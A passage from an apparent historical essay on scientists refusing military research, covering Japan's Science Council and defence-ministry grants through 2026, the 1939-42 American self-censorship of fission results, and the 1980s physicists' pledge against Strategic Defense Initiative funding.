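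Sugita explained to the committee that the refusal was based on Article 23 of the constitution, which guarantees academic freedom, because scientists of different politics could agree on it. Article 9, which renounces war, was the more obvious basis, but scientists disagreed about what it permits, as did the rest of the country, and he saw no reason why they should agree. If the committee had allowed research for self-defence, it would have had to say which technologies are defensive. Since almost any weapon can be used for defence, the limit might have excluded nothing.

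The argument also allowed the committee to confine itself to universities. A person can support the Self-Defense Forces and still think universities are the wrong place to equip them. When one member pointed out that the SCJ also represented scientists at companies and the defence ministry, Sugita replied that the statement addressed them only indirectly.

Sugiyama thinks the SCJ gave up a lot to reach this agreement. The harm that military research might do to society almost disappeared from the discussion, and the statement did not cover the laboratories where most of this research takes place. An argument based on academic freedom does not apply to an arms manufacturer, because its employees never had the freedom to choose their own research.

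A second weakness has become clearer since he wrote in 2017. The ministry can answer scientists who object to secrecy and interference by offering openness and independence, but it can't satisfy those who object to what the weapons do without giving up the weapons. ATLA had begun to strengthen its wording on publication while the committee was still meeting, and some members welcomed this as progress. Others protested that they had never agreed to accept the programme if its terms improved. By 2026 ATLA had answered much of the written objection, though its own staff still monitored the projects and the programme's military purpose had not changed.

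A statement about harm might not have done better. The SCJ might have adopted no statement, or one that a large minority openly rejected. And university applications did stay low for five years after 2017.

### Controlling research where it is used

Sugiyama's other criticism applies to any refusal based on where the money comes from. The SCJ asked for more civilian funding, as if this would deal with dual use, and he gives 3D printing as an example. In 2015 the American company Voxel8 showed a printer that could make a small drone, including its wiring. A co-founder, the Harvard professor Jennifer Lewis, also used related methods to reproduce the main functions of a kidney, with the long-term aim of making artificial kidneys. The US military wanted 3D printing for lighter equipment and for repairs near the battlefield. Without military money the technology might have developed more slowly,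 but civilian demand would have kept development going, and the military could then have bought the printers or read the papers.

Sugiyama concludes that society must control research at the point of use. Governments already do this when they license exports of civilian goods that a foreign army could use. The political scientist Kazuto Suzuki has similarly argued that scientists worry too much about who funds them and too little about how to keep their results out of wars. Suzuki was thinking of foreign states and terrorists, but Sugiyama would also apply such controls to Japan's own defence ministry, covering both the results it uses and the research it does.

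The committee answered that scientists cannot fully control how others use their results, so they should begin with what they can control, which is whether to accept a grant. This is a better answer than Sugiyama allows. A scientist can turn down a grant on her own, but only a government can license the use of technology, and a government that wants a weapon is unlikely to refuse itself permission. ATLA's open publication makes use even harder to control, because anyone can use a published result without asking. Controlling use would require a legislature or court willing to restrain the military, which scientists could campaign for but not provide themselves.

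Even so, he was right that the source of funding shows little, and Sugita had warned the committee that research commissioned by, say, the economy ministry might one day turn out to be closely tied to the military. The government has since organised such ties. The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について* describes a programme in which the defence ministry reviews civilian ministries' research projects with them and selects those that match its needs. The civilian ministry still runs and pays for each project, and keeps the defence ministry informed of the results. For fiscal 2026, the matched projects in energy, sensing and computing alone numbered 90 and were worth ¥129.8 billion, ten times ATLA's grant budget. A researcher on one of these projects could refuse all ATLA grants and still be helping the military.

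### Universities as gatekeepers

Researchers need their institution's consent to apply to ATLA. When the SCJ asked universities to review such projects, it gave the refusal a means of enforcement it had lacked. A university that withheld consent stopped all its researchers from applying, including those who disagreed with the ban.

The same arrangement allowed a university to end its refusal with a single decision. Shinshu University, in central Japan, had barred its staff from applying for the grants on the grounds that others might use their results for military purposes. It reversed this policy in November 2025, and in 2026 its researchers won three grants, one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. According to the Shinano Mainichi, the university says it reviewed the applications strictly but has not made clear how. The newspaper also reports that the university's leaders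 pushed the change through without engaging with the staff and students who opposed it. The newspaper is firmly against the grants, but if its account is right, the change began with the administration, and it is hard to know how many of the university's scientists had changed their minds or had ever supported the ban.

Some German universities have a firmer version of this, a "civil clause" (*Zivilklausel*) in their statutes that commits them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. Administrators can't drop such a clause as quietly as they can change a policy on grant applications, but it also gives opponents a specific rule to campaign against. German politicians who want universities to work more closely with the armed forces have called for an end to civil clauses, and state parliaments, which make the laws governing most universities, can legislate against them. Japan's parliament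 had no such rule to repeal, because the refusal rested on the SCJ's statements and on what academics expected of each other, but the government could change the SCJ.

### Pressure on the Science Council

In autumn 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars whom the SCJ had nominated as members, without explaining his objection to any of them. In October his Liberal Democratic Party set up a project team, which reported in December. It wanted the SCJ to leave the government and become a separate legal body, to give ministers more useful advice, and to let outsiders such as business organisations recommend members. In 2023 the government appointed a panel of 12, which endorsed a separate body that December. Parliament passed a law to make this change in June 2025, and the SCJ became a special corporation in October 2026.

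Officially this made the SCJ more independent, and many foreign academies are outside their governments. Odanaka, an officer of the SCJ and so not a neutral observer, calls the change a paradox. Those academies often rely on endowments and donations, whereas the SCJ will depend largely on public money for the time being. The panel reasoned that the state must therefore oversee the SCJ's finances and operations, and Odanaka expects more government intervention than before. It is reasonable for a government to check how a body it funds spends the money, but overseeing an academy's operations goes further, and critics of defence policy have reason to be nervous about it.

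The Shinano Mainichi says that the 2017 statement brought this pressure on the SCJ. Odanaka's history suggests a broader motive. As Japan's economy declined relative to others, its governments wanted scientists to help with national policy, and the party's team complained that the SCJ did not share "the same sense of urgency and timeframe". Defence research would have been one of several examples. The two explanations are compatible, and neither proves that the government set out to punish the SCJ for its stance on military research.

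The SCJ had meanwhile softened its language. Asia Education Review's *University interest surges as applications triple for Japan's defence fund* describes a "reversal" in 2022, when the SCJ acknowledged that civilian and defence technologies overlap. That word is too strong, because the SCJ had already mentioned a growing recognition that nobody could draw a clear line between the two when it set up its committee in 2016, and it went on to affirm the old statements anyway. Still, the 2022 acknowledgement was enough for university administrators looking for permission.

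In March 2026 the government approved a five-year science plan that called for "organic cooperation" between science and national security, according to Hiru News' *Japanese government wants academics collaborating on defence research*. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026) reports that a strategy adopted on 10 July added research bases outside universities, which are to bring together scientists from various institutions by fiscal 2030. The bases are to be highly secure, according to Hiru News.

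These bases could weaken the refusal more than the grants have. ATLA has kept its university research open, partly because academics would not have taken part otherwise. At a secure site, the same academics could do work they could not publish or show to a foreign student, while their universities remained open. Ukichiro Nakaya's critics stopped objecting once his experiments left the university, and today's critics may find it just as hard to object to what professors do off campus.

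### Why applications surged

Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and an unstable region. Both surely contributed, but neither explains the timing very well on its own.

The state has cut its core grants to national universities since 2004, when it turned them into separate corporations. A university short of money always has a reason to accept it from anyone. But universities were also short of money from 2015 to 2020, when their applications fell by more than four-fifths. Funding pressure explains why the refusal was hard to maintain, but not why universities maintained it until about 2022 and then stopped.

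A more recent reason is the military build-up by Japan's neighbours. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, *防衛力の変革に向けた予算* (2026), the defence ministry says that they are still adding to their air and missile forces and investing heavily in drones, and that conditions have changed faster than it expected when it set its current strategy in December 2022. Japan's planned defence spending rose from ¥6.6 trillion in fiscal 2023 to ¥8.8 trillion in fiscal 2026. The rise in university applications also began in 2023. Fear of attack may have changed some scientists' minds directly, and it probably also made the grants easier to defend in faculty meetings.

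Between 2022 and 2026, university applications rose more than 26-fold, from 11 to 291, while applications from companies and public institutes together roughly tripled, from 91 to 269. A larger defence budget and a more dangerous region should have increased applications from all of these groups, so the rest of the universities' increase needs a separate explanation.

Easier terms are one possible reason for the rise in applications. In 2025 ATLA added subsidies to its commissioned research. Scientists doing commissioned research work under contract for the ministry, and ATLA in principle takes back the equipment afterwards. With a subsidy, scientists pursue their own projects, their institutions keep the equipment, and they own the patents, although they may have to license them to the state. Companies can't apply for subsidies. That year, applications rose by 180 per cent from universities,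 51 per cent from public institutes and 29 per cent from companies, which is the order one would expect if subsidies mattered. But subsidies can't explain all of the growth, because university applications had already doubled in each of the two previous years.

Part of the increase in 2026 may have come from ATLA adding medicine to its themes that year, rather than from any weakening of the refusal. The new themes included emergency care, infectious diseases and the treatment of post-traumatic stress. Medical researchers who applied in 2026 may have been just as willing in 2020, when they had no theme to apply under. Doctors who would never work on a missile might also be glad to take military money to study how to stop bleeding.

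The dates limit how much official pressure can explain. The 2025 call closed on 21 May, before parliament passed the law on the SCJ, so the law's passage cannot have caused that year's applications, though academics could see it coming. The 2026 call closed on 20 May, before the SCJ became a corporation and the government adopted its July strategy, so neither event can have caused the 2026 applications. The refused appointments of 2020 and the SCJ's softer line of 2022 are more plausible causes, but neither had an immediate visible effect, since universities applied 12 times in 2021 and 11 times in 2022.

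Imitation probably explains much of the rest of the rise in applications. The first few universities to apply took the criticism, so the others had less to fear. Norms often collapse this way, slowly at first and then quickly. This pattern explains applications that double or nearly triple year after year better than a budget squeeze that had been going on for two decades. It is still a guess, because no one seems to have asked the applicants why they applied.

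The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, wrote on 20 October 2026 that academia's attitude to defence had "clearly changed". That is true of many university administrations. There is weaker evidence that individual scientists have changed their attitude, since 291 project leaders are a small minority of Japan's academics.

### The case for defence research

Supporters of the grants can make a good case that the refusal deserved to weaken. Japan is a democracy with well-armed neighbours, and its armed forces exist to defend it. Scientists in those neighbouring countries have made no matching promise. If Japanese academics abstain alone, they mainly shift the military balance towards states they trust less than their own, rather than reducing the number of weapons in the region. During the SCJ's deliberations, the committee heard the view that research for self-defence is a duty, and that an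 academy that discourages it restricts the academic freedom of those who want to contribute.

Asonuma adds that it makes no sense to divide advanced technology into civilian and military kinds, and that defence money can pay for research too risky for other funders. His model is DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, which contributed to the origins of the internet and satellite navigation. The US defence department spent $6.6 billion on basic and applied research in 2013, and much of this funded the kind of work that civilian grants support in Japan. Japanese companies and public institutes were going to do defence research anyway, so supporters of defence funding can also question whether the universities' abstention did more than deprive that research of some of the country's best scientists and of the openness that academics insist on.

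The SCJ's committee answered the point about freedom by comparing its statement to the ethical rules that biologists set for themselves, which nobody regards as an attack on biology. The comparison only partly works, because biologists' rules mostly protect patients and research subjects, and few people defend a scientist who breaks them, whereas the SCJ was asking people to hold back from work that many of their fellow citizens think necessary.

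The argument from national defence is harder to answer, and the committee did not try. It said that one could accept the need for defence and still want to keep defence research out of universities. This is a reasonable position, and there is a danger that universities short of money will drift towards whatever the ministry wants to fund. But by taking it, the SCJ conceded that somebody should do the research. Its refusal could then at most protect universities, and a university that felt safe with ATLA's terms had little reason left to say no.

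## The attempt to keep nuclear fission results secret, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 a group of physicists in the United States tried to keep the results of nuclear fission research out of print, so that Nazi Germany could not use them to build a bomb. Unlike the Japanese academics, who gave up a kind of work or at least the funding for it, these physicists wanted to continue their research. Their first attempt collapsed in April 1939. A second, in 1940, stopped American journals from printing anything important on the subject.

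### Why the number of neutrons mattered

In late 1938, scientists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom and splits it in two, releasing millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) explains that the splitting nucleus also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If, on average, fewer than one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction dies out. If two do, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

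A chain reaction requires each fission to release well over one neutron, because many escape or are absorbed by other atoms. In early 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released. Whoever published the number would tell physicists everywhere, including those in Germany, whether a chain reaction was a serious possibility.

### Szilard's private agreement

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked the secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was at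 the time. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian points out that Szilard did not yet know of any reaction that would do what he described.

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, who was then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be cautious. For Fermi this meant playing down a remote possibility, while for Szilard it meant assuming the worst would happen and preparing for it.

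On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to bombs and promised a cable if the Americans agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, without yet saying how many.

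The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed to delay publication. Fermi hated the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number was still unpublished. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, because otherwise they could read his results without sharing their own.

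On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. A group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. By early April the French were the main group that had not agreed.

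Joliot-Curie's group cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that he thought publishing was best, and on 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. The Columbia group then released its own papers.

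*Nature* printed the French estimate on 22 April. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and on 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of very powerful explosives. Weart blames the French paper for setting off official research in both countries. It was probably not the only cause in Germany, since Reed says that a talk on fission at the University of Göttingen led another scientist to write to the authorities.

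### Why one holdout was enough

Szilard's agreement needed every group that could make the measurement to take part, because a single publication would reveal the result to everybody, however many other laboratories withheld it. Engineers who refuse to work for an employer don't need to be unanimous, since losing most of them causes the employer trouble even if a few stay.

Joliot-Curie had reasons to refuse besides a belief in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power much closer. If they kept quiet and someone else published first, they might lose the credit and the money to develop it. They did not expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented pact, which they had heard about only from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. Weart thinks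 they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

The French had never promised anything, and nobody could punish them for publishing. Szilard argued that silence would eventually force them to cooperate. He may have been right, but the Americans would have had to keep withholding their own results while a competitor published. Fermi was unwilling to do this, and George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless.

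### Journals as a gate

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to intervene. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who withheld papers, since they had not yet built reputations and would lose the most. The committee did nothing. In April 1940, an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

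Szilard was already trying to do this one paper at a time. He held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. In late May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission.

But Szilard could only approach authors he knew about. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted. They had not realised that their result had anything to do with fission and saw nothing dangerous in it, so an appeal to conscience would not have stopped them.

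In the spring of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, review sensitive papers before publication. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit*, a 1975 interview, he described his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Because some colleagues were prejudiced against Szilard, Breit left him off the list of people he consulted.

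When editors were unsure whether to publish a paper, they sent it to Breit, who circulated it to his subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. Weart says that Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks.

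Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than every physicist. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so even if an author had never heard of the danger, the paper reached an editor who had. Breit also proposed to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. According to Inference (2021), the discoverers of plutonium, for example, submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* that did not appear until after the war. In April 1946, the journal received an official statement supporting the release of such papers, according to APS News (2024).

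Journal screening alone does not explain the committee's success, though, and a similar committee might well have failed in the spring of 1939. Tate had cooperated then too, but that had not stopped Joliot-Curie, who could publish in Europe. By June 1940 France was collapsing, and British and German scientists had their own reasons for silence, so Americans had much less reason to worry that foreign competitors would publish first. Americans were also more frightened by then. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

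Scientists soon lost control of the secrecy. Wellerstein describes how it passed gradually between 1939 and 1943 from individuals who censored themselves to journals, then to civilian officials, and finally to the army. The people who began the secrecy and most of the military planners expected it to be temporary, but much of it outlasted the war.

### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

The best-known claim for the secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram had changed his mind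 about secrecy and persuaded him to keep the figure private.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, tested German graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water but never got enough. Weart writes that publishing the Columbia figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Reed, too, blames an error by Bothe for Germany's choice of heavy water.

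*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) makes this much less likely. It recalculates the wartime measurements with modern data and puts the neutron absorption of Bothe's graphite at about 7.7 millibarns, compared with the 9.2 he reported. The best American graphite came to 4.1 and pure carbon to 3.2. Bothe had overestimated the absorption, but his graphite really was much worse than the best American graphite, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

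Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. The German army knew about the boron by February 1942, when it judged purer graphite practically impossible to make. The Americans were lucky to find an unusually clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. The government took over a manufacturer's production to process it. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of coke of any kind for making steel.

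Fermi's unpublished figure was 3.0, close to the true value for pure carbon. Park and colleagues think he got it by mistake, since his graphite also contained boron. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, had predicted exactly the same figure in 1939. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have suspected impurities a few months before Hanle found them, but he would still have had no clean graphite. Keeping the figure secret therefore probably made little difference. Hiding Turner's paper on plutonium may have been more valuable, as Weart believes, but it is hard to know what the Germans would have done with it.

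### What the silence revealed

The missing papers also gave information away. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

The inference itself is well supported, and the historian David Holloway describes it in his book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Its effect is much less certain. According to a 1995 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the letter alone probably would not have made a difference, because Soviet spies were supplying better evidence. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report explaining how to build a bomb had reached Moscow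 by October 1941. Officials did not act on it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Reports of German work then reached Stalin by another route. On 28 September 1942 he signed the order *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, restarting research and asking whether a bomb was possible. The project stayed small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945.

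Flyorov's inference was fairly easy to make. TIME had reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific journals and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice. The journal appeared less often partly because of censorship and partly because most American physicists had moved to war work and had little to publish. Complete silence would probably have followed even without Breit, but the committee might have hidden its purpose better by letting through more of the harmless nuclear papers.

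The secrecy also had gaps. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a method for calculating how much uranium a bomb would need, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it in 1941 to estimate that a bomb would need ten kilograms.

### Refusing to publish and refusing to work

Most of the physicists who kept these secrets did not object to an atomic bomb in American hands. Szilard pressed the US government to support fission research while asking colleagues to keep it secret, and he helped Fermi build the first working reactor, which started up in December 1942. The physicists withheld publication but continued the research and accepted funding for it. They wanted to keep the enemy from catching up, and their silence suited a government that wanted the weapon for itself. According to CERN Courier, by the end of the war Szilard was among the scientists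 who warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had abandoned their attempt. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

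Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb in July 1945. Thousands of people remained, and he later said he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not encourage them to follow. Many may not have wanted to leave. Breit, who had moved to other weapons work because he thought the bomb would come too late for the war in Europe, believed that many of the project's scientists valued it for their research and post-war careers. Rotblat had more influence after the war, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

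## The physicists' boycott of missile defence money in the 1980s

By May 1986, some 6,500 American scientists had pledged to take no money from the missile defence programme. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos four decades earlier without telling his colleagues why, they wanted everyone to hear about their refusal, especially Congress. The programme could manage without most of them, so the boycott's effect depended mainly on whether politicians took the refusal as evidence that the programme would fail.

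### Research money for a missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Thomsen (2018) explains in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* that the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, so a shield might have to stop thousands at once, and even one warhead getting through would be devastating. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", paid for research on sensors, ways to shoot down missiles, and the computers that would control the battle.

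National laboratories and companies did most of the research for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In 1984 the programme set up an office to bring in universities, many of which were short of money. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Star wars’ stirs debate at colleges*, some researchers saw SDI grants as their only way to survive. Officials promised that nearly all the university work would be basic research and that any secret work would happen off campus. Japan's defence ministry made similar promises when it designed its ATLA grants three decades later.

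Critics suspected that the office also wanted to benefit from the universities' reputations. In 1985 the presidents of MIT and Caltech objected when the office named their institutions as part of a research consortium that only a couple of their professors had joined. An SDI official told the Monitor that a grant did not mean the university endorsed SDI, but did show that it supported the research, since it had to approve any work on campus.

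### The pledge

In mid-June 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating a petition among the faculty (Physics Today, 1985). John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started another that summer, and the organisers later merged the two.

In the joint text, which Thomsen reprints, the signatories argued that no defence could reliably protect the American population from a Soviet attack, and that a weaker defence would speed up the arms race. They expected SDI money to blur the line between open and secret research, and thought that anyone who took part would help the programme win political acceptance, whatever their private opinion of it. They promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They could still take other military money, and the text included no way to check whether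 anyone kept the promise.

By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed it at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986). In October 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's ‘star wars’* put the total at nearly 7,000, including nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 top-ranked physics departments. These figures came from the organisers, but SDI officials disputed their importance rather than their accuracy.

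A large share of leading academic physicists had therefore signed, but they were a small part of the workforce that SDI needed. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the country's engineers and technical staff had signed, and that SDI involved very little basic research. Universities were due to receive only about 5 to 10 per cent of the money.

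### Who took the grants

SDI officials responded to the boycott by pointing to the number of grant applications, which was close to 2,000 in August 1985 and later reached 2,600. "We don't really get excited by two or three universities," said Dwight Duston, who worked in the office that made the grants. With so many applicants, the office could fund someone else when a physicist refused.

The scientists who replaced the boycotters may have been less able. Robert Sproull, a former president of the University of Rochester who supported SDI, complained that prominent scientists were discouraging many of the brightest young people from working on it. James Ionson, who ran the university office, reportedly replied to such worries that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. That is a poor answer for a project like SDI, which depended on ideas nobody had had yet. But neither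 side seems to have shown that the quality of the research fell.

Researchers who took or wanted the money were often already doing work that suited the programme. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts, and thought specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams were the most likely to take part (Physics Today, 1985). *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* (Charles) describes one Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, who used SDI money to fund his work on growing semiconductor crystals. Shealy would presumably have done this work for any funder, so it is hard to say how much his grant helped missile defence.

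A few recipients of SDI money had never applied for it. The government moved some researchers' existing grants to the SDI office, in several cases without telling them. One case, at Boston College, was discovered only when a newspaper for academics printed a list of everyone receiving SDI money. A scientist who judges research by its funder can therefore end up breaking a boycott because the government transferred a grant.

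### David Parnas resigns

The best-known refusal came from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had no objection to military work. He had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent years on software for military aircraft. In 1985 the SDI organisation put him on a panel, at $1,000 a day, to study the computing a missile battle would require. He resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the programme known to have quit.

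With his letter, Parnas sent eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He begins by contrasting software with most other engineering, in which a small change has a small effect. If a beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twelve, an engineer can assume that it will hold eleven. But a program has a vast number of separate states, and it can work perfectly in one and fail completely in the next. Programmers can't examine them all, so they make software reliable by testing, using and repairing it. As examples of repairs in the field, Parnas mentions programmers whom the Navy flew to ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam with debugging notes on their walls.

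Nobody could test missile defence software under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The program would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, while the enemy was destroying some of the computers running it.

Parnas also considered whether mathematicians could prove the program correct instead of testing it. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, though researchers have since verified much longer ones. His other objection, which has held up better, was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack whose details the enemy would choose.

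Not every expert agreed with Parnas. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist on the same panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced either way. The panel's report (Eastport Study Group, 1986) concluded that the necessary computing and software were within reach. Worden complained that physicists wrongly believed SDI was aiming for a perfect defence, when its purpose was to deter war. Parnas's argument is much stronger against a shield that must never fail than against a partial defence that makes an attacker less confident. But Reagan had asked for a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a partial one would not have done that.

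In his last essay, Parnas responded to colleagues who had told him that the software could not be built, but that SDI should continue because it would fund good research. He asked whether it was honest to take public money on those terms. He also doubted that the research would be good, because SDI's managers were too busy promoting the programme to judge it. He pointed out that all the panel's members stood to profit if the programme continued.

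### Refusal as expert testimony

The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* observes that a physicist who only wanted to avoid SDI money could have done so silently. The signatories refused publicly because they wanted to send a message to Congress and voters. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, thought Congress would see every funding application as a scientific endorsement of Reagan's plan. Weissman suspected that the programme had wanted academics largely for advertising, and said the boycott had instead produced a great deal of negative advertising.

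Refusal can be more convincing than an opinion because the person refusing gives something up. Scientists usually gain from a large new programme in their field, so outsiders have reason to discount their enthusiasm. When scientists turn the money down, they probably believe what they say about the project. Unlike a strike, such testimony does not need a large share of scientists to take part. The panel could do without Parnas, but he had seen the problem from the inside and gave up a well-paid post to say that it was insoluble.

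Most signatories gave up much less. A cosmologist or pure mathematician with no prospect of an SDI grant loses nothing by promising not to ask for one. At Princeton, 60 per cent of the mathematics faculty and 75 per cent of the physicists signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. At Illinois, 53 of 73 physicists had signed by the end of September 1985, but the pledge had less support among the engineers, who were probably better placed to win contracts. This fits the idea that people signed more readily when they had less to lose, although the engineers may also have had a higher opinion of the project. Readers of the list could not tell which signatories were giving up a real chance of funding, and open letters on AI have the same problem.

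Signing carried some risk even for people who would never have received an SDI grant. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told a Senate committee that he was not keen to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". The director of an army laboratory in Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who opposed SDI, then withdrew the order after heavy criticism. A physicist with other military grants therefore had some reason to keep quiet. But the risk to each person was small once thousands had signed, and a theorist with civilian funding faced almost none.

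Another weakness is that the pledge went further than most physicists wanted to go. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group opposed to SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Those interviewed opposed deploying SDI by 62 per cent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21. The boycotters were therefore refusing to do research that most physicists supported. A congressman who looked only at the list of signatories would have been misled about physicists' views on research, though he would have had a fairly accurate idea of their views on the shield. Two-thirds of those interviewed thought it unlikely that SDI could protect the whole population, and opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about the subject.

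Defenders of SDI replied that much of the relevant information was secret, so most signatories could not judge it. This objection is fair for lasers under development, but less so for Parnas's argument, which relied on what any experienced programmer knew. Scientists might also sign to please their colleagues. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had deep concerns about SDI himself, warned against pressuring colleagues. Pressure helps establish a norm of refusal, but it makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes.

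### Why Congress cut the budget, and why SDI ended

Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress cut the SDI request for fiscal 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, and also cut the request for 1988. The $3.5 billion was still more than three times what the government had spent on this kind of research in 1983. At most, the boycott had helped to slow the programme's growth. This was Kogut's stated aim, since he hoped Congress would use the time to reconsider.

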